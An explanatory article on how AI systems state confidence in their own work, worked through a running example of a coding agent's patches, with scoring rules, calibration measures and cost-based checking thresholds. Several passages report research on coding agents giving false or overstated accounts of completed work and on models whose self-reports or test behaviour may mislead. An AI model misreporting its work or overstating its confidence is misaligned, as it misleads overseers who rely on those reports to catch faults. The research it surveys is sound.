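# How AI systems should report uncertainty about their own reliability to overseers

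## What an AI's uncertainty report is and what an overseer does with it

An AI system's uncertainty report is a statement about how far people can rely on the system, including how likely an answer is to be right, whether a task will succeed, and whether the system followed its instructions. It may be a percentage, a phrase such as "probably correct", or an assertion with no hedge. Its readers are overseers, the people who decide whether to accept, check, correct or stop what the system does. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long assigned probabilities to events in the world, but an AI system reporting on its own reliability assigns them to its own work, which the overseer often has no time to examine.

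Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, submits 100 patches (proposed changes to a program's code) overnight. For each patch, the agent states the probability that it is right. Seventy of the patches work and thirty do not, but nobody yet knows which. The reviewer has time to read 30 of them closely and must merge the rest more or less unread.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions average 107 lines across four files. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it worked. If such estimates are sound, an organisation can send patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accept those with high estimates automatically,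 but unsound estimates would let broken code through. An overseer can also ask for an estimate before the work starts, to decide whether to commit resources to it, or halfway through, to decide whether to stop.

Reviewers do run short of time in this way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests (changes submitted for review) carried the company's label for AI authorship. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so thinner review had done no visible damage there. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590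 developers at a large multinational and interviewed 24 more, who described fatigue and shallow or skipped review. Developers who used AI tools to help them review had no less difficulty keeping up.

### Four steps from the system to the decision

The number beside a patch helps only if the agent has some information about its own reliability and states it. The reviewer must then understand the statement as meant and make a better decision because of it. Any one of these four steps can fail while the other three work.

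Suppose the agent has no information about which of its patches work. It writes 90% beside every one, and that number faithfully reflects its internal state. The reviewer takes this to mean that each patch has a nine in ten chance of working and merges them all, including thirty broken ones. The reviewer's reasoning was sensible, and the error came from the agent's lack of information. Kaddour and colleagues saw something close to this, with the estimates for patches that worked and patches that failed overlapping almost completely.

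In other cases, a model has internal information about its reliability but doesn't report it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe, a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity, to a model answering questions with no mention of confidence. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got each question right, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's written confidence did not reflect that signal. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that probes gave better probabilities than the ones a forecasting model wrote down. A coding agent with this problem would have an internal signal that separates the seventy good patches from the thirty bad ones, but would still write "this resolves the issue" under all of them.

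An overseer can also misread a sound confidence figure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about such percentages. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was correct or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified". Several switched between readings within the same hour. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but a reviewer who thinks 70% means that 70% of a patch is correct could look for the faulty 30% and keep the rest, and one who thinks 95% means "already tested" could skip the tests.

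Finally, the reviewer may understand the number and still decide no better. For example, the agent marks a patch at 55%, and the reviewer reads it for twenty minutes but misses the fault, because it lies in a part of the program that the reviewer knows no better than the agent does. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had participants guess people's incomes with help from a model of similar skill. Confidence scores helped participants trust the model at the right moments, but that alone was not enough to improve the joint decisions. The researchers suggested that improvement may also depend on whether the person knows something the model does not. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with a model's answers and showed some of them the model's uncertainty.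 The displays changed how often people agreed with the model and how much they checked elsewhere, but did not reliably improve accuracy, perhaps partly because the questions were hard.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. These probabilities are one way to measure the model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence in a code patch is harder to measure because the same fix can be written in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording reveals little about whether the code works. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes getting around this by showing the model its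 own answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

The simplest way to get an uncertainty report is to ask the model for a number or phrase that expresses its confidence. The model generates this answer like any other text, so whatever shaped its writing also shapes the confidence it states. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models rarely express doubt partly because developers train them towards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers without hedges.

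The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers. If the agent runs ten times on the same task and eight of the patches behave alike, 80% can serve as the confidence. This requires ten runs instead of one, and a model that misreads the task the same way every time will produce high confidence in a wrong answer.

Researchers have not settled which source is best. According to Steyvers and Peters, token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour each of the three, and shows that whether token probabilities or stated confidence ranks higher can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Some of the conflict arises because some comparisons test how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, while others test how closely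 they match how often the answers are right.

### Claims about competence, conduct and alignment

The probability an agent gives that its patch works is a competence claim, a claim that an answer is right or a task will succeed. Tests the agent has not seen can show within minutes whether the patch works, though a fault they miss may surface only after weeks of use. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was accurate. Patches marked 80% should fail one time in five, so it takes the results of many such patches to show that 80% was too high or too low.

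The agent also writes a summary under the patch: "I added the missing check and ran the full test suite; all tests passed." This is a conduct claim, meaning a claim about what the system did. It is already true or false when the reviewer reads it, regardless of what later happens to the patch, and the reviewer can usually settle it immediately by checking the log of the agent's commands. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

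An agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately, or do good work and describe it falsely. Graders therefore try not to count a bug as a lie. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, treats a defect in the code without a misleading report as an ordinary error. It counts a failed hidden test towards deception only if the agent had seen evidence of the problem and its report concealed or contradicted that evidence. *AgentSWE* applies a similar rule and calls a completion report unsupported only when the agent's own records contradict it.

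Real reports often mix accounts of what an agent did with predictions that it will work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from actual programming sessions against the records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent said its change "ensures tables exist" in a database, but its code discarded every instruction that would have created them. The agent's statement reads like an account of work done, but it is also a prediction that the fix works, in effect a competence claim at 100%. How often agents misreport depends heavily on what one counts. In the small planted tests of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring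 Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the fourteen agent configurations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done.

An alignment claim is about the system's aims or how it would behave in other situations, such as "I would not delete a failing test to make a patch pass, even if nobody would notice." A single log showing such a deletion refutes the claim, but no number of clean logs proves it, because two systems can behave identically in every tested situation and differently in the next one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this argument and adds that the difficulty grows if a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Tests can still find violations and bound the system's behaviour within the range they cover, but they cannot certify its aims.

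Where a test exists, overseers can compare the claim with the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict, for instance, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback, and then measured how often they did. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, or almost no relation. Even after the models had seen the exact test items, their answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about "capable AI agents in general". By contrast, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through further training described themselves as more harmful, and then as less harmful when their behaviour improved. The paper recommends such self-reports as a supplement to behavioural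 tests and warns that a model capable of strategic deception could misreport.

### Base rate, calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

AI systems make many claims about their own competence, and the outcomes become known, so overseers can track how accurate the claims are. Four quantities matter, and they are easy to confuse.

The base rate is how often an event happens across all similar cases. In the running example it is 70%, since 70 of the 100 patches work. The rate depends on the system and the kind of task. On the same 100 problems, Kaddour and colleagues measured success rates of 35%, 27% and 22% for three models from early 2026. A reviewer who knows only the base rate knows that about 30 of the patches are broken but can't tell which ones.

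An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), answers that a model gives at 45% confidence should be right 45 times in 100. If the agent gives each of twenty patches an 80% chance of working and sixteen of them work, it is calibrated at that level.

Discrimination is how well the reports separate successes from failures, whatever numbers they use. It can be measured by how often a randomly chosen working patch has a higher number than a randomly chosen broken one. Discrimination is perfect if this always happens, and no better than chance if it happens only half the time.

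Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. An agent that averages 90% on patches of which 70% work is overconfident by 20 points. Because this is an average, errors can cancel. Suppose the agent gives 90% to fifty patches, of which 30 work, and 50% to another fifty, of which 40 work. Its average is 70%, the same as its success rate, so its overconfidence is zero. But both stated probabilities are wrong, and a reviewer who checks the patches with the lower one first would start with the half that works more often.

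An agent's confidence estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reviewer decide which patches to check. If the agent writes 70% beside each of 100 patches and 70 of them work, its calibration is perfect. But a reviewer who has time to check 30 patches has to pick them at random, and will find about nine of the 30 broken ones. One model that Kaddour and colleagues tested came close to this. After they statistically rescaled its estimates, the gap between stated and observed success shrank to about one percentage point. That kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, though, and a working patch still ranked above a broken one only 58% of the time.

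A reporter can also be poorly calibrated and still separate correct responses from incorrect ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical reporter that gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. On the 100 patches, it would be overconfident by almost 30 points, and anyone who took its 99% at face value would merge them all. A reviewer who had noticed the pattern would check the 30 patches marked 99% and find every faulty one.

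People can learn to make that correction, at least under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants judged whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone, and were told the truth after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI that was right half the time, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. But the feedback was immediate, and the experimenters had made the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones far more sharply than the coding agents' estimates did. A reviewer who merges a patch unread may learn of a fault weeks later, or never connect it with the patch's confidence estimate.

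## Theory: scoring probability reports and deciding what to check

An overseer can judge an agent's probabilities only by comparing many of them with what happened. Meteorologists call this forecast verification and have argued for more than a century about how to do it. Their methods also apply to predictions about code patches because "90% chance that this patch works" has the same form as "90% chance of rain".

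Suppose a new batch of 100 patches is harder than the last. The agent gives 40 of them a 90% chance of working, and 30 of those work. It gives the other 60 a 50% chance, and 15 of those work. The base rate is therefore 45%, while the average stated probability is 66%, so the agent is overconfident by 21 points. Its reports are still useful because the patches marked 90% work three times as often as the others, and a good score should reflect both this and the overconfidence.

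### The Brier score

The most common score for probability reports comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that existing scoring methods tempted forecasters to choose whichever forecast would score best, since working that out was often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought.

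To compute the Brier score, count each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

A patch marked 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it works and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. A patch marked 50% contributes 0.25 either way. The total for the batch is 30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 60 × 0.25 = 23.4, and dividing by the 100 patches gives a score of 0.234.

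That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. An agent that could not tell its patches apart, and knew only the base rate, would write 45% beside every patch and score 0.2475. The actual agent does slightly better than that. Brier showed that the base rate is the best probability to give if the forecast is always the same, and illustrated this with ten rain forecasts. It rained three times, and on Brier's doubled scale the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's score was less than half the base-rate score, whereas the coding agent's is about 5% lower than its own base-rate score.

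Scores from different sets of tasks are not comparable in this way. If 95% of patches work, an agent can report 95% for each one and score 0.0475 without knowing anything about which ones will fail. Meteorologists try to correct for this with a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the base-rate score, or about 0.055 here. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores can reward a forecaster for misstating its beliefs even when the underlying score does not. With the Brier score, the gain from misstating them becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

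### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

Suppose the agent believes that a patch will work with probability q, and writes p. By its own lights, it has a chance q of scoring (1 − p)² and a chance 1 − q of scoring p², so its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Differentiating the expected score with respect to p gives −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the agent gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting q, the probability it believes.

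The expected score can be rearranged as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which shows how much a misstatement worsens it. The first term is the square of the misstatement, and the second depends only on the agent's belief. If the agent believes 75%, it expects to score 0.1875 by writing 75%, 0.21 by writing 90% and 0.25 by writing 100%. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

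The squaring is needed to keep the score from rewarding exaggeration. If the score were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, an agent that believed 75% would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 75% but only 0.25 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the reporter's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, while the plain distance is not proper. Scoring a report only on whether the outcome it called more likely happened is proper but not strictly proper, because an agent that believes 75% loses nothing by reporting 51% or 100%.

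The proof assumes that the reporter cares only about its expected score and that the report does not affect the outcome. It also covers only honesty, not accuracy. An agent that sincerely believes each patch has a 90% chance of working should report 90%, but it will score poorly if the patches work only 75% of the time.

### The logarithmic score

Gneiting and Raftery trace another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, to at least 1952. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to what happened, so lower is better. A patch marked 90% scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if it works and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it fails. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is again zero only when p = q.

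The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. On the batch of 100 patches, the agent's logarithmic score is 0.678 and the base-rate score is 0.688, so the agent is slightly ahead under both rules. If it had written 99% instead of 90% beside the same 40 patches, its Brier score would rise from 0.234 to 0.248, about the same as the base-rate score, but its logarithmic score would rise to 0.879, far worse than the base-rate score. If it had written 100%, its Brier score would be 0.25, but its logarithmic score would be infinite because ten of those patches failed.

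A single infinite score makes an average useless, so evaluators often cap the score. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make quick decisions, raises any probability below 0.0001 to that value before taking the logarithm, so the penalty for a single error is at most about 9.2. But under this cap, a model that claims to be wrong once in a million times gets the same penalty for an error as one that claims to be wrong once in ten thousand.

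### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A score of 0.234 could come from an agent that has little information, or from one that has a lot and expresses it badly. The two need different remedies. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated them by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

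Calculating the terms starts with grouping reports that state the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of successes in each group, weighted by group size. Despite its name, it measures how unreliable the stated probabilities are, so smaller is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall base rate, and larger is better. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by 1 minus the base rate, so it depends on the tasks and not on the reports.

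| | Marked 90% | Marked 50% | All 100 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Share that worked | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| Reliability | 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.009 | 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.25)² = 0.0375 | 0.0465 |
| Resolution | 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.45)² = 0.036 | 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.45)² = 0.024 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | | | 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 |

The result is 0.0465 − 0.06 + 0.2475 = 0.234, as before. The agent's information about its patches lowers the score by 0.06, but poor calibration adds back 0.0465, more than three quarters of that.

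Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same terms. It replaces each stated probability with the success rate of its group, so 90% becomes 75% and 50% becomes 25%. These recalibrated reports score 0.1875. The reliability term is the raw score minus the recalibrated score, 0.234 − 0.1875. The resolution term is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, 0.2475 − 0.1875. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits this way. Under the logarithmic score, the recalibrated reports score 0.562, so the reliability term, which measures the loss from miscalibration, is 0.115, and the resolution term, which measures the gain from the agent's information, is 0.126.

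A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated agent, every point lies on the diagonal. This agent's two points, one at 90% stated and 75% observed and the other at 50% stated and 25% observed, both lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The vertical distances to the diagonal give the reliability term, and the distances to a horizontal line at the 45% base rate give the resolution term. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group of verification researchers, advises also checking the number of forecasts behind each point, since a point based on three patches means little.

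Overseers can correct poor calibration afterwards, but not poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material for weather forecasters, say of forecasts in general that statistical correction can bring stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies but cannot make the forecasts better at separating one kind of case from another. An overseer with good records can learn to read this agent's 90% as 75%, but still won't know which ten of those 40 patches are broken. The correction also depends on the agent and its tasks staying much the same, so a new model version or a different kind of work could make the old records misleading.

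Resolution can also overstate what the overseer learns from the agent. Suppose the 40 patches marked 90% were all one-line fixes and the other 60 all changed several files. If the reviewer's records already showed that these two kinds of patch succeed 75% and 25% of the time, the reviewer could have scored 0.1875 without asking the agent. Siegert argues that the overall base rate is often too weak a comparison, and recommends comparing against the best forecast that would otherwise be available. JWGFVR also warns that pooling unlike cases can make forecasts look more skilful than they are.

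### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Research on AI models more often reports expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the reports into bins by stated probability, such as 0-10% and 10-20%. They take the absolute gap between each bin's average stated probability and its success rate, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of reports in it. For the 100 patches, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.21.

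ECE does not measure discrimination. It is zero for an agent that writes 45% beside every patch, and also for one that correctly sorts the patches into 75% and 25% groups. The constant 45% gets a much better ECE than the actual agent but a slightly worse Brier score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can push ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, but that this does not minimize the Brier score.

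The result also depends on how the reports are binned. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the reports are 35% and half are 65%, while the true probability is 50% throughout. The average report is 50%, so the bin's error is zero, even though every report is off by 15 points. Putting the two values in separate bins would reveal the error. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a review which warns that the choice of bins lets analysts "fudge results", on purpose or by accident.

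Narrower bins create a different problem, because each holds fewer reports and chance then has a larger effect. Suppose ten patches each have a 50% chance of working, and the agent writes 50% beside each. By luck alone, the share that works will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average. With 1,000 patches, the average difference falls to about 1 point. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a disadvantage of ECE that a model whose calibration stays the same gets a lower ECE when tested on more data. To allow for chance, *TypedBench* simulates outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated probabilities, and divides the measured ECE by the simulated one. The ratio averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, but can reach about 1.5 by chance.

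The split into reliability and resolution has these difficulties too. If an agent gives every patch a different probability, such as 87.3% for one and 91.2% for another, each group contains a single patch and has a success rate of either 0 or 100%. Recalibration then looks perfect, and as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Researchers can group nearby values, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score. The paper describes an alternative, isotonic regression, which replaces the stated probabilities with the best-fitting ones that never reverse their order.

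There is a case for comparing the raw score with the score after a good recalibration, as Siegert's method does. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* proposes replacing ECE with the Brier score's miscalibration term. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) shows that ECE is also such a comparison, with recalibration done by replacing each report with its bin's success rate. Because ECE always recalibrates this way, it can underestimate miscalibration when bins suit the data poorly.

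Unlike ECE, AUROC measures discrimination and not calibration. It is the share of pairs of one working and one broken patch in which the working patch has the higher reported probability, with ties counting as half. The batch has 45 working and 55 broken patches, which make 2,475 pairs. The working patch has the higher probability in 1,350 pairs and the same probability in 975, so AUROC is (1,350 + 487.5) / 2,475, or about 0.74. One of the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.58.

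The abbreviation stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of working patches accepted against the share of broken ones accepted, at every possible cut-off. If the reviewer accepted only patches marked 90%, for instance, 30 of the 45 working patches would get through, along with 10 of the 55 broken ones. The better the reports separate working patches from broken ones, the larger the area under the curve.

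*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that AUROC is less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because a ranking does not show what the numbers mean. Whether AUROC is less useful depends on the overseer's situation. A reviewer who has time for exactly 30 checks and considers all faults equally serious needs only the ranking. If they checked 30 of the patches marked 50%, they would find 22 or 23 broken ones on average, compared with 16 or 17 if they chose at random, and recalibrating the numbers would not change this. A reviewer who can choose how many patches to check also needs the probabilities.

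### When to check

Let C be the cost of checking a patch and L the loss from merging a broken one. Assume for now that a check catches every fault. If the chance of failure is f, checking costs C, and merging unread costs fL on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when fL > C, or

f > C / L.

This ratio is the checking threshold. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when to grit a road or protect a crop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* says users gain most by taking protective action whenever an event's probability exceeds their ratio of cost to loss.

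The threshold for checking depends on the overseer, not the agent. Suppose a check counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 5, so a patch is worth checking when its chance of failure is above 20%. The agent reports a 10% chance of failure for each of 40 patches and a 50% chance for each of another 60. A reviewer who trusts these numbers merges the 40 unread and checks the 60. Ten of the unread patches are broken, for a loss of 50, and the checks add 60, for a total of 110. Checking all 100 patches would have meant a loss of 100, so this reviewer would have done better to ignore the agent's reports.

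A second reviewer works on a program where a missed fault costs only 3. The threshold is now 33%, and this reviewer merges and checks the same patches as the first. The ten missed faults now cost 30, which brings the total to 90, compared with 100 for checking everything, so the overconfident report that harmed the first reviewer helps this one.

With a check costing 1, other losses give the following totals.

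| Loss from a missed fault | Checking threshold | Trusting the raw reports | Using recalibrated reports | Knowing only the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 82.5 | 75 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 33% | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 20% | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 8% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Miscalibration changes a decision only when the stated and actual chances of failure fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The patches marked 90% have a stated chance of failure of 10% and an actual chance of 25%, so a reviewer with a threshold of 20% wrongly merges them. At thresholds of 33% and 8%, both chances fall on the same side, so overconfidence about those patches does no harm. At a threshold of 67%, the reviewer makes the wrong decision about the other group, whose stated chance of failure is 50% but whose actual chance is 75%.

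At a loss of 5, recalibration removes the harm but brings no gain. Both groups fail more than 20% of the time, so the reviewer should check everything. The agent could save this reviewer work only by identifying some patches that fail less than 20% of the time, which requires better resolution.

ECMWF expresses the value of a forecast on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the base rate and 1 means perfect knowledge. A reviewer with perfect knowledge would make only 55 checks, one for each broken patch. Trusting the raw reports therefore has a value of (100 − 90) / (100 − 55), or 0.22, when a missed fault is as bad as 3 checks, and −0.22 when it is as bad as 5. An overseer with a record of past outcomes can avoid the negative value without changing the agent. In this example, the second-column reviewer would do so by also checking patches marked 90% when a missed fault is as bad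 as 5 checks. JWGFVR notes that the best cut-off on the stated probabilities may differ from C / L.

The threshold for checking is higher when checks miss some faults. If a check catches only a share d of the faults, it prevents an average loss of dfL, so it is worth making when f > C / (dL). With a cost of 1 and a loss of 5, a reviewer who finds half of the faults should check only patches with more than a 40% chance of a fault. The patches most in need of checking may also be the hardest to check, in which case a single value of d would be too simple.

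The checking rule also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Suppose an unchecked broken patch causes a loss of 1, and overseers' checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent states a chance of failure f, and each overseer checks if their own cost is below f. If the patch works, those checks were unnecessary, and their cost averages f²/2 across all overseers. If the patch is broken, each overseer who didn't check loses 1 instead of the smaller cost of a check, and this excess loss averages (1 − f)²/2 across all overseers. In both cases, the average is half the patch's Brier score.

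The Brier score measures the avoidable loss to overseers of every kind, all weighted equally. Gneiting and Raftery set out this relationship for proper scores in general and show that the logarithmic score puts more weight on the extremes. Under the logarithmic score, an overseer for whom a missed fault is 100 times as bad as a check counts about 25 times as much as one for whom it is twice as bad. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice where failures are very harmful, provided any limit on extreme probabilities is low enough not to interfere.

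Neither score is enough for a particular overseer to decide whether to rely on an agent. On this batch, the raw reports beat the base rate under both scores, yet the reviewer with a loss of 5 loses an extra 10 by using them. *TypedBench* therefore also uses the loss from each kind of error. It compares choosing the most probable answer with choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, and reports the difference as the value of calibration.

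### Consistency, quality and value

Forecasters and the people who use their forecasts often disagree about which forecasts are good. In a 1993 essay, Murphy traced some of this disagreement to three meanings of "good". A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps people make better decisions. A strictly proper score gives forecasters a reason to be consistent. The Brier score, ECE and AUROC measure aspects of quality, and the totals in the cost table measure value.

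Murphy showed by example that a loss of consistency lowers both quality and value. Suppose the agent correctly believes that its two groups of patches have success rates of 75% and 25%, but writes 90% and 50%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.1875 to 0.234, and the total expense for the reviewer with a loss of 5 rises from 100 to 110. Murphy called ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage quoted in Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. An agent does this when it has doubts about a patch but writes only "this resolves the issue".

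Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value can even fall as a measure of quality improves. For example, the reviewer with a loss of 5 does worse using the agent's raw reports than using the base rate, even though the reports have a better Brier score. An excellent forecast can also be useless, and JWGFVR's guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Similarly, an agent's report that it is 99% sure of its spelling corrections, even if accurate, does not help a reviewer who would have merged them anyway.

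Consistency is the hardest of the three to measure, because a record of forecasts and outcomes does not include what the forecaster believed. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who evaluated a set of weather forecasts in detail, said they could not assess it. Similarly, when an AI agent reports 90%, the record does not show whether it believed 90% and was mistaken, or had an internal signal indicating 75%. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence about the agent's internal state, such as the probes that found better probabilities inside models than the models reported.

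## Theory: reports by a system that is rewarded for them or changes the outcome

The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score assumes that the reporter cares only about that score and that the report does not affect the outcome. Neither assumption is safe for a coding agent. Its developers may have trained it with rewards that don't depend on how accurate its confidence is, and a reviewer uses its reports to choose which patches to check. Checking a patch can change whether it fails, and a failure in an unchecked patch may go unnoticed.

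### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. A model with a chance q of being right earns q points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should guess however small q is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade this way, including SWE-bench, which grades a patch only on whether it passes the tests.

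Their explanation begins earlier, when a model learns by imitating a large body of text. The model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers choose models and methods largely by scores that count abstaining as failure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question, is wrong more than three quarters of the time, and still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors.

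The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected score for answering is q − L(1 − q). This is positive when q > L / (1 + L), so an examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t should set

L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3 and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

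In the earlier batch, 40 patches each have a 75% chance of working and 60 each have a 25% chance. Suppose the agent knows these chances and may write "I could not fix this" instead of submitting a patch.

| Penalty for a broken patch | Confidence threshold | Submit all 100 | Submit the better 40 | Submit none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −120 | 0 | 0 |
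| 9 | 90% | −450 | −60 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the agent loses 15 points by holding back the weaker patches, even though this spares the reviewer 45 broken ones. With a penalty of 1, holding them back is the best choice. At 3, the better patches are exactly at the threshold, so the agent's expected score is the same whether it submits them or not. At 9, it should submit nothing.

An overseer can work out the penalty from the checking threshold. Suppose a patch goes to a reviewer whenever the agent abstains, and a missed fault is as bad as five checks. The agent should then let a patch through unread only when its chance of working is above 80%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4. The agent's choice shows the reviewer only whether its confidence is above or below 80%. A second reviewer who weighs missed faults against checks differently would need a new answer, but both reviewers could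 use a stated probability.

Critics object that penalties would make products worse or more expensive. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that consumers want confident answers to every question and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, though it accepts that the expense is justified in some fields. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, supports penalties for factual questions but points out that in other work, such as coding new features, attempts that might fail are useful. This applies to many patches. If an automated test can expose a bad patch in a minute, a reviewer would rather have a patch marked 30% likely to work than no patch.

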